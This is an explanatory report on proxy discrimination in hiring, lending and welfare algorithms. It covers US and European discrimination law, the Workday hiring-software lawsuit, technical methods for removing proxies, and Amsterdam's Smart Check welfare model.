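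Reviewers can also correct a model more easily when they have information it lacks. Child-welfare workers may learn details from a call that are missing from the algorithm's data. The résumé screeners had only the same documents as the supposed AI.

Additional information can also mislead people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. Less accurate judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. A reviewer who responds to such a detail may introduce a proxy that the model did not use.

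Incentives affect how reviewers use what they know, and permission to override a system does not determine which mistakes they will fear most. Kentucky judges became more lenient when a recommendation shielded them from blame, but extended that leniency less often to Black defendants. The Italian and German professionals would have earned more by following the AI, yet mostly relied on their own judgement.

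The reviewers' own biases can also oppose the model's. Suppose reviewers acting alone would produce a gap of $h$ between men's and women's approval rates, the model recommends a gap of $m$, and reviewers give the advice a weight of $w$. A simple approximation of the final gap is

$$g = (1-w)h + wm$$

If reviewers favour women by 4 percentage points and the model favours men by 20, then $h$ is −4 and $m$ is 20. With a weight of 0.10, women keep an advantage of 1.6 points. With a weight of one sixth, the biases cancel exactly, and with a weight of 0.30, men have an advantage of 3.2 points. The last case resembles the European experiment, where professionals who had favoured women began to favour men when they used the generic AI. Advice with no gap, where $m$ is zero, shrinks the reviewers' own bias, as the fair AI did for gender.

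The approximation fails for nationality, because the bias towards Germans remained even with the fair AI. Reviewers may have given the advice less weight when it supported an applicant from a group they disliked. In that case, $w$ differs between groups, and a gap can remain even with an unbiased model.

If an employer relies on opposing biases to cancel out, the women whom the model marks down are still disadvantaged, just as an unfair screen harms the women it rejects even if later interviews favour women. The balance will also change when the employer updates the model or replaces the reviewers. If the new reviewers and the model both favour men, no weight between zero and one on the model's recommendation can eliminate the gap between men and women.

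## When the law treats reliance on a proxy as discrimination

If reviewers leave a model's bias in place, a rejected applicant may still be able to challenge the result in court. For example, an employer's software might reject everyone with a career gap of more than a year, and so accept 70% of women and 90% of men without receiving data on anyone's sex. Whether this is unlawful depends on what the applicant can prove, how good the employer's reason for the rule is, and which country's law applies.

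### How a claim of indirect discrimination works

The US test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the power company required employees to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against it. The Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US employment discrimination statute, at the consequences of employment practices and not simply the motive.

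Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. The applicant must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

Applicants have struggled with the requirement to identify a "particular" practice. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. The Supreme Court said these figures were not enough and the workers had to identify the practice that produced them. However, Title VII lets an applicant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. This may cover a model's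 score that combines hundreds of features, in which case the applicant might not have to isolate one of them.

UK law begins with a similar requirement. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that a claimant must point to a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The claimant does not have to show that the career-gap rule harms every woman, or prove why gaps are more common among women. A man who suffers the same disadvantage from the rule can also claim, under a provision that Parliament adopted in 2024 from EU case law.

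EU and UK law differ from US law mainly in what the employer has to justify.

| Step | US, Title VII | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Applicant identifies the career-gap rule | Applicant identifies the career-gap rule |
| Disadvantage | Applicant proves that the rule causes the gap between 70% and 90% | Applicant proves facts from which a court could conclude that the rule disadvantages women |
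| Justification | Employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Employer proves that the rule is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Applicant proves that one exists, works equally well, and that the employer refuses it | Part of the employer's justification, since a rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would do |

Suppose a short skills test would find equally good workers while accepting 82% of women and 85% of men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.96. A US applicant has to identify that alternative and prove it works, usually without the employer's data, while a developer with the data can search for alternatives by computer. In the EU or the UK, an employer that never considered a skills test would struggle to show it needed the career-gap rule.

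A justification can succeed even when the disadvantage is real. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition checks make more mistakes with some groups of drivers. The company might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe. Because indirect discrimination law allows that argument, claimants have a strong reason to frame the case as direct discrimination if they can.

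### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Direct discrimination is much harder to defend legally than indirect discrimination. In *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. Predictive accuracy would have been the insurers' best argument in an indirect discrimination case, but it made no difference here.

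US law rarely treats reliance on a proxy as disparate treatment, which requires either intent or an explicit classification. Most scholars therefore assume that a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving out the protected characteristic, unless someone chose a proxy in order to exclude a group. European courts do not require intent, and they treat some criteria as so closely tied to a characteristic that using one amounts to using the other. Pregnancy is the classic example. In *Dekker*, the EU court held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination, although many women are not pregnant.

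Weerts and colleagues turn the case law into a two-step test. The first step, proxy capacity, is to establish whether the criterion has an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, is to establish whether the criterion significantly influenced the worse result.

UK judges apply the first step strictly. They require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. If $A$ is the characteristic and $D$ means that the criterion puts a person at a disadvantage, the condition is

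$$P(A=a \mid D=1) = 1$$

The reverse, $P(D=1 \mid A=a) = 1$, is not necessary. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The difference in pension ages disadvantaged only men. The council lost even though men under 60 or over 64 were no worse off than women of the same age.

The career-gap rule fails this test. If equal numbers of men and women apply, a quarter of the people it rejects are men, so a woman would have to claim indirect discrimination. Postcodes almost always fail it too.

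Sargeant and Magnusson call a feature that passes this test an "exact proxy" and say that EU law takes the same approach. Weerts and colleagues read the EU cases as somewhat broader, and *WABE* supports their reading. In that case, the EU court held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. But the narrower ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so its correspondence with religion is not exact.

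Weerts and colleagues suggest that judges often ask, in effect, whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex. In a country without same-sex marriage, a gay couple could say they would be married but for their sexual orientation, so a credit model that rewards marriage would directly discriminate against them. A resident of a mostly minority postcode usually can't say with the same certainty that she would live elsewhere but for her ethnicity.

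The answer to this question differs for two proxies that look equally strong in the census records Weerts and colleagues analysed. Nearly all the people recorded as "wife" were women, and all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues think a court would almost certainly find an inextricable link between "wife" and sex, because the word itself depends on the person's sex, and one odd record would hardly change that. The case for birth in Laos is weaker, because there are only 23 records and the EU court held in *Jyske Finans* that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. By the same reasoning, Dutch parents would have found it hard to show that the childcare model's citizenship indicator was direct discrimination by ethnic origin rather than nationality.

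For the second step, suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.80, and changing "wife" to "husband" raises one woman's score from 0.78 to 0.83. The word "wife" changed her result, which satisfies this step even if her debts lowered the score by more. But a characteristic that is only part of the background does not count. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the reason for her dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship.

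Proxies made of several features raise a harder problem. Courts could probably understand a proxy that combines a former boys' school with a graduation year, but nobody knows whether they would accept that 30 features together are inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer their test as a way to find warning signs, and they caution that a model that passes may still discriminate directly in some other way.

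Deleting sex from a model's inputs largely protects a US firm from a disparate treatment claim, but it does not protect a UK firm that keeps an exact proxy. Sargeant and Magnusson add that UK law has no general ban on considering a protected characteristic. Including one may be lawful when it makes a model more accurate without treating anyone less favourably, though there is no official guidance on this.

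### Disadvantaged groups that the law does not name

Both kinds of claim need a protected characteristic. The UK Equality Act lists nine, including race, sex, disability, marriage and pregnancy. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a lender that refuses applicants because they use an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone may indicate something about income, and the refusal penalises people for how much they spent on it. But the refusal is lawful because the Act does not protect spending habits, income or poverty.

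Because discrimination law covers only listed protected characteristics, people harmed by a model in the same way can have different legal claims. Suppose a credit model wrongly marks down two postcodes by the same amount. In the first, 80% of residents belong to an ethnic minority that makes up 20% of the lender's applicants. The second has the same ethnic mix as the lender's other customers, but most residents are on low pay. People in the first postcode can argue that the model disadvantages the minority, and in the UK their white neighbours can claim too. People in the second would need to show that a protected group, perhaps disabled people, is over-represented there. If they can't, they have no claim under discrimination law, however bad the prediction is.

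The list of protected characteristics varies from law to law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance, a characteristic Title VII does not mention. The European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", so judges can extend it, but the Convention mainly binds governments rather than private lenders. Every model treats some people worse than others, and even a longer list could not protect all of them, because the law has to leave lenders free to refuse people who are unlikely to repay.

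### The US retreat from liability for effects

The federal government is now trying to narrow the *Griggs* test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules for organisations that receive federal money, partly to carry out the order. Effective 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a neutral lending criterion could be unlawful because of its results.

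The Office of Legal Counsel made the government's argument most fully in an opinion to the EEOC on 9 June 2026. According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears liability for these effects will start choosing people by race to even out the numbers. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city did not have strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

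The Office also objects to how much work it takes to defend a test. To show that a test is valid, an employer that follows the Uniform Guidelines has to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study. The Office thinks this burden pushes employers towards racial balancing because it is cheaper.

The proposal would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, with three limits. Employers could defend any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are job related. Applicants would need firm proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. They would also have to prove that an alternative works as well and costs no more, with any reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness favouring the employer.

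These limits would decide many cases about models. Suppose 22% of workers with a career gap leave within a year, compared with 20% of those without one. That difference would probably be enough to make the rule "helpful", but a European court would ask whether so small a benefit justifies rejecting 30% of women and 10% of men. The focus on intent matters even more, because a test for hidden motives will miss most proxies that a model picked up without anyone intending it.

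Defenders of the *Griggs* test reply that it makes employers drop requirements that serve no purpose, which is different from choosing people by race. White workers without a high-school education also gained when Duke Power could no longer require one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Ricci*, argued that the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact serve the same goal, and that an employer may abandon a test with unequal results if it has good reason to doubt that the test is a business necessity.

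The disagreement is over whether an employer makes a racial decision when it checks results by race and then changes a rule for everyone. The Office says it does if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. This puts a careful employer in an awkward position, because it cannot find a proxy without looking at group results, and replacing the model afterwards could look like the decision New Haven made. The government's worry is reasonable where an employer adjusts scores to reach a target, but less persuasive where the employer removes a feature that never predicted good work.

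The Office's reading also fits the history poorly, because the lower courts in *Griggs* had found no discriminatory intent and Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office answers that the Supreme Court was dealing with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

### Claims that survive the federal changes

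The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and Title VII has not changed. Job applicants can therefore still bring disparate-impact claims, although they can expect less help from the EEOC. The opinion expressly leaves aside age discrimination, which a different statute covers. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. People refused other kinds of credit are worse off because they would have to persuade a court, without relying on Regulation B, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does.

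Judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so a change in federal policy cannot settle what the statute means. Plaintiffs can also sue under state law, and California's has already become important in the leading case on hiring software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software that employers use to sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its tools. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Others have since joined the case, which now includes claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The applicants argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College,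 a historically Black college. Workday denies all the claims, and no court has found that its software discriminates.

Employment law normally applies to employers, and Workday did not hire or reject anyone in its own name. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024, partly because Mobley had not adequately explained why Workday should be liable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting his amended complaint. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), Lin accepted in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent", and, if the allegations are true, employers had given Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates. Lin dismissed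 the claims of intentional discrimination.

Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that Lin limited when a vendor counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A vendor may therefore be liable for what its own AI does, while the employer is responsible for the criteria it sets. When a model learns from an employer's past choices, it may be hard to tell whether the vendor's AI or the employer's criteria produced a disparity, and Lin has left that question for later.

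In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can join. This decision required only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday then argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed, but Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports. The age claim could therefore still fail on appeal, regardless of whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

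The same March ruling dismissed one applicant's disability claim because the claim did not explain how the software could disadvantage her. The amended complaint alleges that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that resemble treatment and recovery, which often accompany illnesses such as cancer and so can act as proxies for disability.

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed that claim to continue. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants for procedural reasons. At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations would be unlawful if they were true. The ruling therefore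 means a career gap can support a claim of disability discrimination by proxy, but it does not establish that Workday's tools use career gaps.

The applicants suing Workday will have difficulty proving their claim, partly because they lack two obvious sources of evidence for its first step, showing that the software caused a disparity. In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which sit in separate accounts that Workday may not freely open. It also ruled that Workday's bias tests of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, are privileged because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice.

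They asked Lin in September to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. The company also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

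The last of these arguments is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. The applicants cite a Workday witness who said that its system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. To learn whether the software made a difference, one would have to compare how often each group advanced at employers with the features on and off, and the data belong to the employers.

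## Changing the data or the model to reduce proxy discrimination

An organisation that finds a proxy in its model can try to remove the proxy's influence by changing the data, the way the model learns, or the scores and thresholds used to make decisions. For all the methods in the table, the developer needs to know who belongs to which group while building or testing the model. Only group-specific thresholds require that information about each new applicant.

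| Method | What it changes | Group data in development | Group data in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a proxy | The list of inputs | Yes, to find the proxy | No |
| Adjusting a feature | The values of one input | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | How much each past case counts | Yes | No |
| Averaging over the characteristic | The weights on the other inputs | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Everything the model learns | Yes | No |
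| Group-specific thresholds | The score a person needs | Yes | Yes |

### Deleting or adjusting a feature

Deleting the proxy is the simplest fix. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan argues that a lender should do this whenever it would not reduce accuracy. He imagines a bank that predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts, which are useful only because they indicate a divorce. If military service, which in this example is unrelated to marital status, predicts default equally well, the bank has no reason to keep the other two variables. Where deletion would reduce accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop a cap on a model's total proxy power.

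*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* points out that nearly all inputs correlate with race, so banning every correlated input is unlikely to work in practice. Deleting only some of them can increase disparity. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two yes/no features together act as a proxy. Deleting one and retraining the model raised the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%. The paper's method reduced the disparity to zero by altering the data of people in one group, but using it requires knowing each new applicant's group.

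Sharma, whose proxy test looks for the most revealing region of a feature, proposed in November 2026 to alter a flagged feature instead of deleting it. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict default but also reveals age. If a lender counts anything over ten years as ten, a 60-year-old with a 35-year history gets the same value as a 30-year-old with a ten-year history. The feature still separates new borrowers from established ones.

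Sharma's feature adjuster learns such changes automatically. It takes an applicant's other features $o$, calculates a correction $g(o)$ and adds it to the proxy $x$. During training, it looks for the correction that minimises

$$D\big(x+g(o),\,Z\big)+\lambda\,\lVert g(o)\rVert$$

$D$ is the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature. The second term penalises large corrections, so a high $\lambda$ leaves the feature almost unchanged. $D$ jumps whenever someone moves between regions, so Sharma trains the adjuster on a smoothed version of it.

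In simulations, three features were strong enough proxies to fail Sharma's test, and all three passed after adjustment. When the features were also good predictors, the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma then tried the method on a model that used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. In that data, low education is a weak proxy for belonging to "some other race".

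| Version of the education feature | Highest group share in any region | Ranking accuracy gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Lightly adjusted | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Heavily adjusted | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjuster clearly does better than random noise, which removes useful information as fast as it hides group membership. However, even the unchanged feature improved the model's ranking accuracy by only about 0.01, so there was little accuracy to lose in this test.

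The lender's model also receives the other features used to calculate the correction, so a flexible model could in principle learn to subtract the correction and recover the original proxy. Sharma's figures for proxy capacity would not reveal this, because they measure the adjusted feature on its own. They also don't show whether more members of the group would get a favourable decision.

### Reweighting past cases

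Reweighting leaves the features alone and makes some past cases count more than others during training. A common version gives each person in group $a$ with label $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

Suppose a city's records cover 100 Dutch and 100 foreign benefit applications, and inspectors labelled 40 of the Dutch and 60 of the foreign ones as suspicious. Each suspicious foreign application gets a weight of 0.83 and each suspicious Dutch one a weight of 1.25. These weights are reversed for the unsuspicious applications. Both groups now have a weighted total of 50 suspicious applications, so a feature that predicts suspicion only because it reveals nationality no longer helps the model.

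The method is designed to remove the whole difference between the groups' labels. That is reasonable if the difference comes from prejudiced inspectors, but if part of it reflects a real difference in risk, the model will underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in the other. Reweighting by nationality is also not designed to reduce disparities by sex or age, and it can widen a gap between men and women.

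### Including the characteristic, then averaging over it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that sounds paradoxical, because it uses the protected characteristic in order to stop other features from standing in for it. The developer includes the characteristic when fitting the model, then replaces each person's value with the population average when making predictions. In the ideal lookup table, the prediction becomes

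$$\hat r(x)=\sum_z P(Y=1\mid X=x,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

For a model that never receives $Z$, the last term is $P(Z=z \mid X=x)$, the group's share among people with the same features. This share is how a postcode brings the risk of the group that lives there into the prediction. Pope and Sydnor's version uses the same share for everyone, whatever their features.

In the earlier postcode example, the true risk of default is $0.05 + 0.02X + 0.10Z$. Group members make up 80% of applicants inside the postcode, 20% of those outside and 50% overall. Fitting the model with group membership $Z$ included gives the postcode $X$ only its own weight of 0.02. Setting $Z$ to the overall share of 0.5 for everyone then gives a predicted risk of 0.12 inside the postcode and 0.10 outside.

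| Model | Inside | Outside | Gap between group averages | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group deleted | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Group averaged over | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| Group and postcode deleted | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.057 |

The typical error is the root mean square difference between a person's predicted and true risk. Averaging removes the proxy effect and predicts better than also deleting the postcode. This fits the advantage Pope and Sydnor claim for their method, which they illustrate with data from a US system that profiles unemployed people for re-employment services.

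The method does not predict the difference in risk between the groups, so it underestimates every member's risk by 0.05 and overestimates every non-member's by the same amount. A lender that sets interest rates this way undercharges all members and overcharges everyone else. It could recover the lost accuracy by directly measuring the cause of the difference, such as savings, but that would widen the gap between the groups again.

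Removing the proxy effect may also change no decisions. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.10, it still refuses everyone inside the postcode, and the selection-rate ratio is still 0.25. With a threshold between 0.12 and 0.15, the correction would let the lender accept people inside the postcode whom it would otherwise refuse. With a threshold between 0.07 and 0.10, the correction would make the lender refuse people outside the postcode whom it would otherwise accept. Any other threshold would leave every decision unchanged. In this example, the correction matters more for prices than for yes-or-no decisions.

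Prince and Schwarcz's possible remedies include requiring models to isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. This requirement could conflict with other rules, because the first step is to include the suspect variables in the model. According to IZA World of Labor (2021), states that comply with privacy laws like the EU's have made it unlawful to include variables such as gender, age and ethnicity in a statistical model.

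### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses two models. The first predicts the target, and the second, called the adversary, tries to recover each person's group from the first model's scores. The first model learns to predict well while making the adversary fail. If $L_{pred}$ is its prediction error and $L_{adv}$ is the adversary's error, it minimises

$$L_{pred}-\lambda L_{adv}$$

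Meanwhile, the adversary learns to reduce $L_{adv}$. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up to hide the group. After training, the deployer discards the adversary and no longer needs group data.

In the postcode example with the group deleted, an adversary that guesses "member" for every score of 0.15 and "non-member" for every score of 0.07 is right 80% of the time. To reduce that to 50%, the first model has to give everyone the same score of 0.11. A high $\lambda$ therefore removes even the postcode's own 0.02, which Pope and Sydnor's method keeps. Their method lets a group have worse scores if legitimate features explain the difference, but a fully successful adversarial model removes any difference between the groups' scores.

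The result depends on how well the adversary can identify group membership. An adversary that detects only straight-line relationships would miss a group whose members cluster in the middle of the range, as correlation did in Sharma's simulations. Training can also be unstable because each model has to keep adapting to the other.

### Setting different thresholds for different groups

A deployer can also keep the model unchanged and set a different score threshold for each group. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.80. In group $b$, 60 of 100 applicants qualify, compared with 42 of 100 in group $a$, where another 18 score around 0.775. Lowering the threshold for group $a$ to 0.75 equalises the selection rates. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, the 18 extra loans lose an average of 0.125 units each, or 2.25 units in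 total.

This method gives precise control and requires no retraining, but the deployer must know each applicant's group. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) notes that a developer cannot apply a standard correction of this kind if the characteristic is unavailable when the model is in use. Inferring race from names and addresses would give some people the wrong threshold.

Using different cut-off scores for each group carries the greatest legal risk. An applicant in group $b$ who scores 0.78 is refused a loan that an applicant in group $a$ with the same score would get, solely because of group membership. That looks like disparate treatment under US law. Since 1991, Title VII has also expressly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

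### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can build many models and choose one with a smaller gap between racial groups, without changing anyone's score by race. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists, because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people, a phenomenon researchers call model multiplicity.

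Suppose groups $a$ and $b$ each have 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay. One model wrongly refuses 15 applicants in group $a$ and wrongly approves five in group $b$. It therefore approves 35 people in group $a$ and 55 in group $b$, a selection-rate ratio of 0.64. Another model wrongly refuses five applicants and approves five in error in each group, so it approves 50 in both. Each model makes 20 mistakes among 200 applicants, so a developer who looks only at accuracy could pick either.

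Developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one. They vary the input features, the way they fill in missing data and the settings of the learning algorithm. Black and colleagues want developers to also record the gap between groups for each version, and to choose the version with the smallest gap among those that perform about equally well. They expect this to require a modest amount of extra computing for the relatively simple models common in lending and hiring.

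A search works by redistributing a model's mistakes, so it can achieve little when the model makes few of them, even if the model's gap is large. Black and colleagues accept that a search may find only a small improvement, and that some flawed systems should not be in use at all.

#### The Upstart dispute

The best-documented search in practice concerned Upstart, the lending company that also funded Sharma's research. The law firm Relman Colfax examined Upstart's model under an agreement with two advocacy groups and published its conclusions in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). The firm found no quantitative evidence that any variable acted as a close proxy, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants, so deleting individual proxies would not have been an obvious remedy.

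Relman Colfax tried different combinations of inputs to Upstart's model and different technical settings. According to Black and colleagues, it found several models that had a smaller disparity and performed within the original model's margin of uncertainty. The search took almost two years, and Relman Colfax reports that Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete.

Upstart accepted nearly all the firm's other recommendations but said the proposed alternative would make its model unacceptably less accurate. It offered its own alternative, but the Student Borrower Protection Center, one of the two advocacy groups, says the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* reports that the monitor considered whether an alternative must exactly match the original's measured performance,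 regardless of uncertainty, to be a critical issue.

Neither side's position is entirely convincing. If an alternative model had to match the original's accuracy exactly, the lender could reject it over a difference that may be due to chance. But a score within the margin of uncertainty doesn't prove that the two models are equally good, and testing both on the same borrowers could reveal a difference smaller than that margin. The parties needed to agree beforehand on how much accuracy the lender should give up, which is partly a legal question.

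They might also have moved faster if Upstart had searched from the beginning. Black and colleagues therefore want to require companies to search, since companies have the data and the development tools. Fagan doubts that a company would search properly for evidence against its own model. He would leave the task to plaintiffs, provided they can get data for testing.

#### Improvements that disappear on new data

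An alternative model can also look fairer by chance. Suppose a developer trains 200 models, each with a long-run selection-rate ratio of 0.75, and tests each one on a separate sample of 400 applicants from each group. If the groups' average selection rates are 45% and 60%, the highest ratio in these tests will be about 0.89. If the lender adopts that model, its ratio will probably fall back to around 0.75.

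*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites earlier researchers' warnings that fairness improvements may not generalise to new data. If regulators accept results from the training data, a company could also choose whichever model happens to look fairest on that data, a practice known as D-hacking. Black and colleagues recommend testing gaps between groups as rigorously as accuracy, for example on records the developer kept out of the model search.

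*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test that regulators can use when a company claims that no better model exists. With a large sample, the test almost never rejects the claim when it is true, and almost always rejects it when an alternative would bring an improvement large enough to matter in practice. The test is less useful for a small employer, whose sample may be too small for that guarantee to hold.

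Lenders also face the selective labels problem, which is that they don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. If an alternative would approve more of those people, lenders can't easily evaluate the decisions it changes.

### Whether the correction is itself discrimination

All these methods require someone to look at group membership, and critics object that this makes them race-conscious. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that developers who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people do not necessarily discriminate against white people. Some scholars assume that they do, and defend the practice as affirmative action. That defence became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-based college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*.

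Black and colleagues add that the Harvard case concerned using race to tip decisions about individual applicants. A developer who compares the racial effects of several models makes no decision about an individual based on race, and the chosen model treats people with the same features alike. The Court also decided the case under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private companies.

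This reply does not work for group-specific thresholds, which treat two people with the same score differently, but it works well for Pope and Sydnor's method. In the postcode example, their correction raises the predicted risk of everyone outside the postcode from 0.07 to 0.10, members and non-members alike, and lowers it for everyone inside. Training a model to equalise selection rates is harder to defend, and Black and colleagues concede that it may raise legal concerns. Even a search among models may not satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, because its objection depends on the employer's purpose.

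### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested several of these safeguards on real welfare applicants. The city meant its Smart Check model to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to send to investigators. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of incorrect applications. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging applicants can harm them.

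Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a welfare model that the city trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The first version was still biased. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on its confidential data. In these tests, how biased the first version appeared depended heavily on the choice of measure.

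| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

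The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. In tests on past applications, this almost eliminated the gap between those two groups, and the model seemed more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. A council that represents benefit recipients had already called on the city to abandon the experiment.

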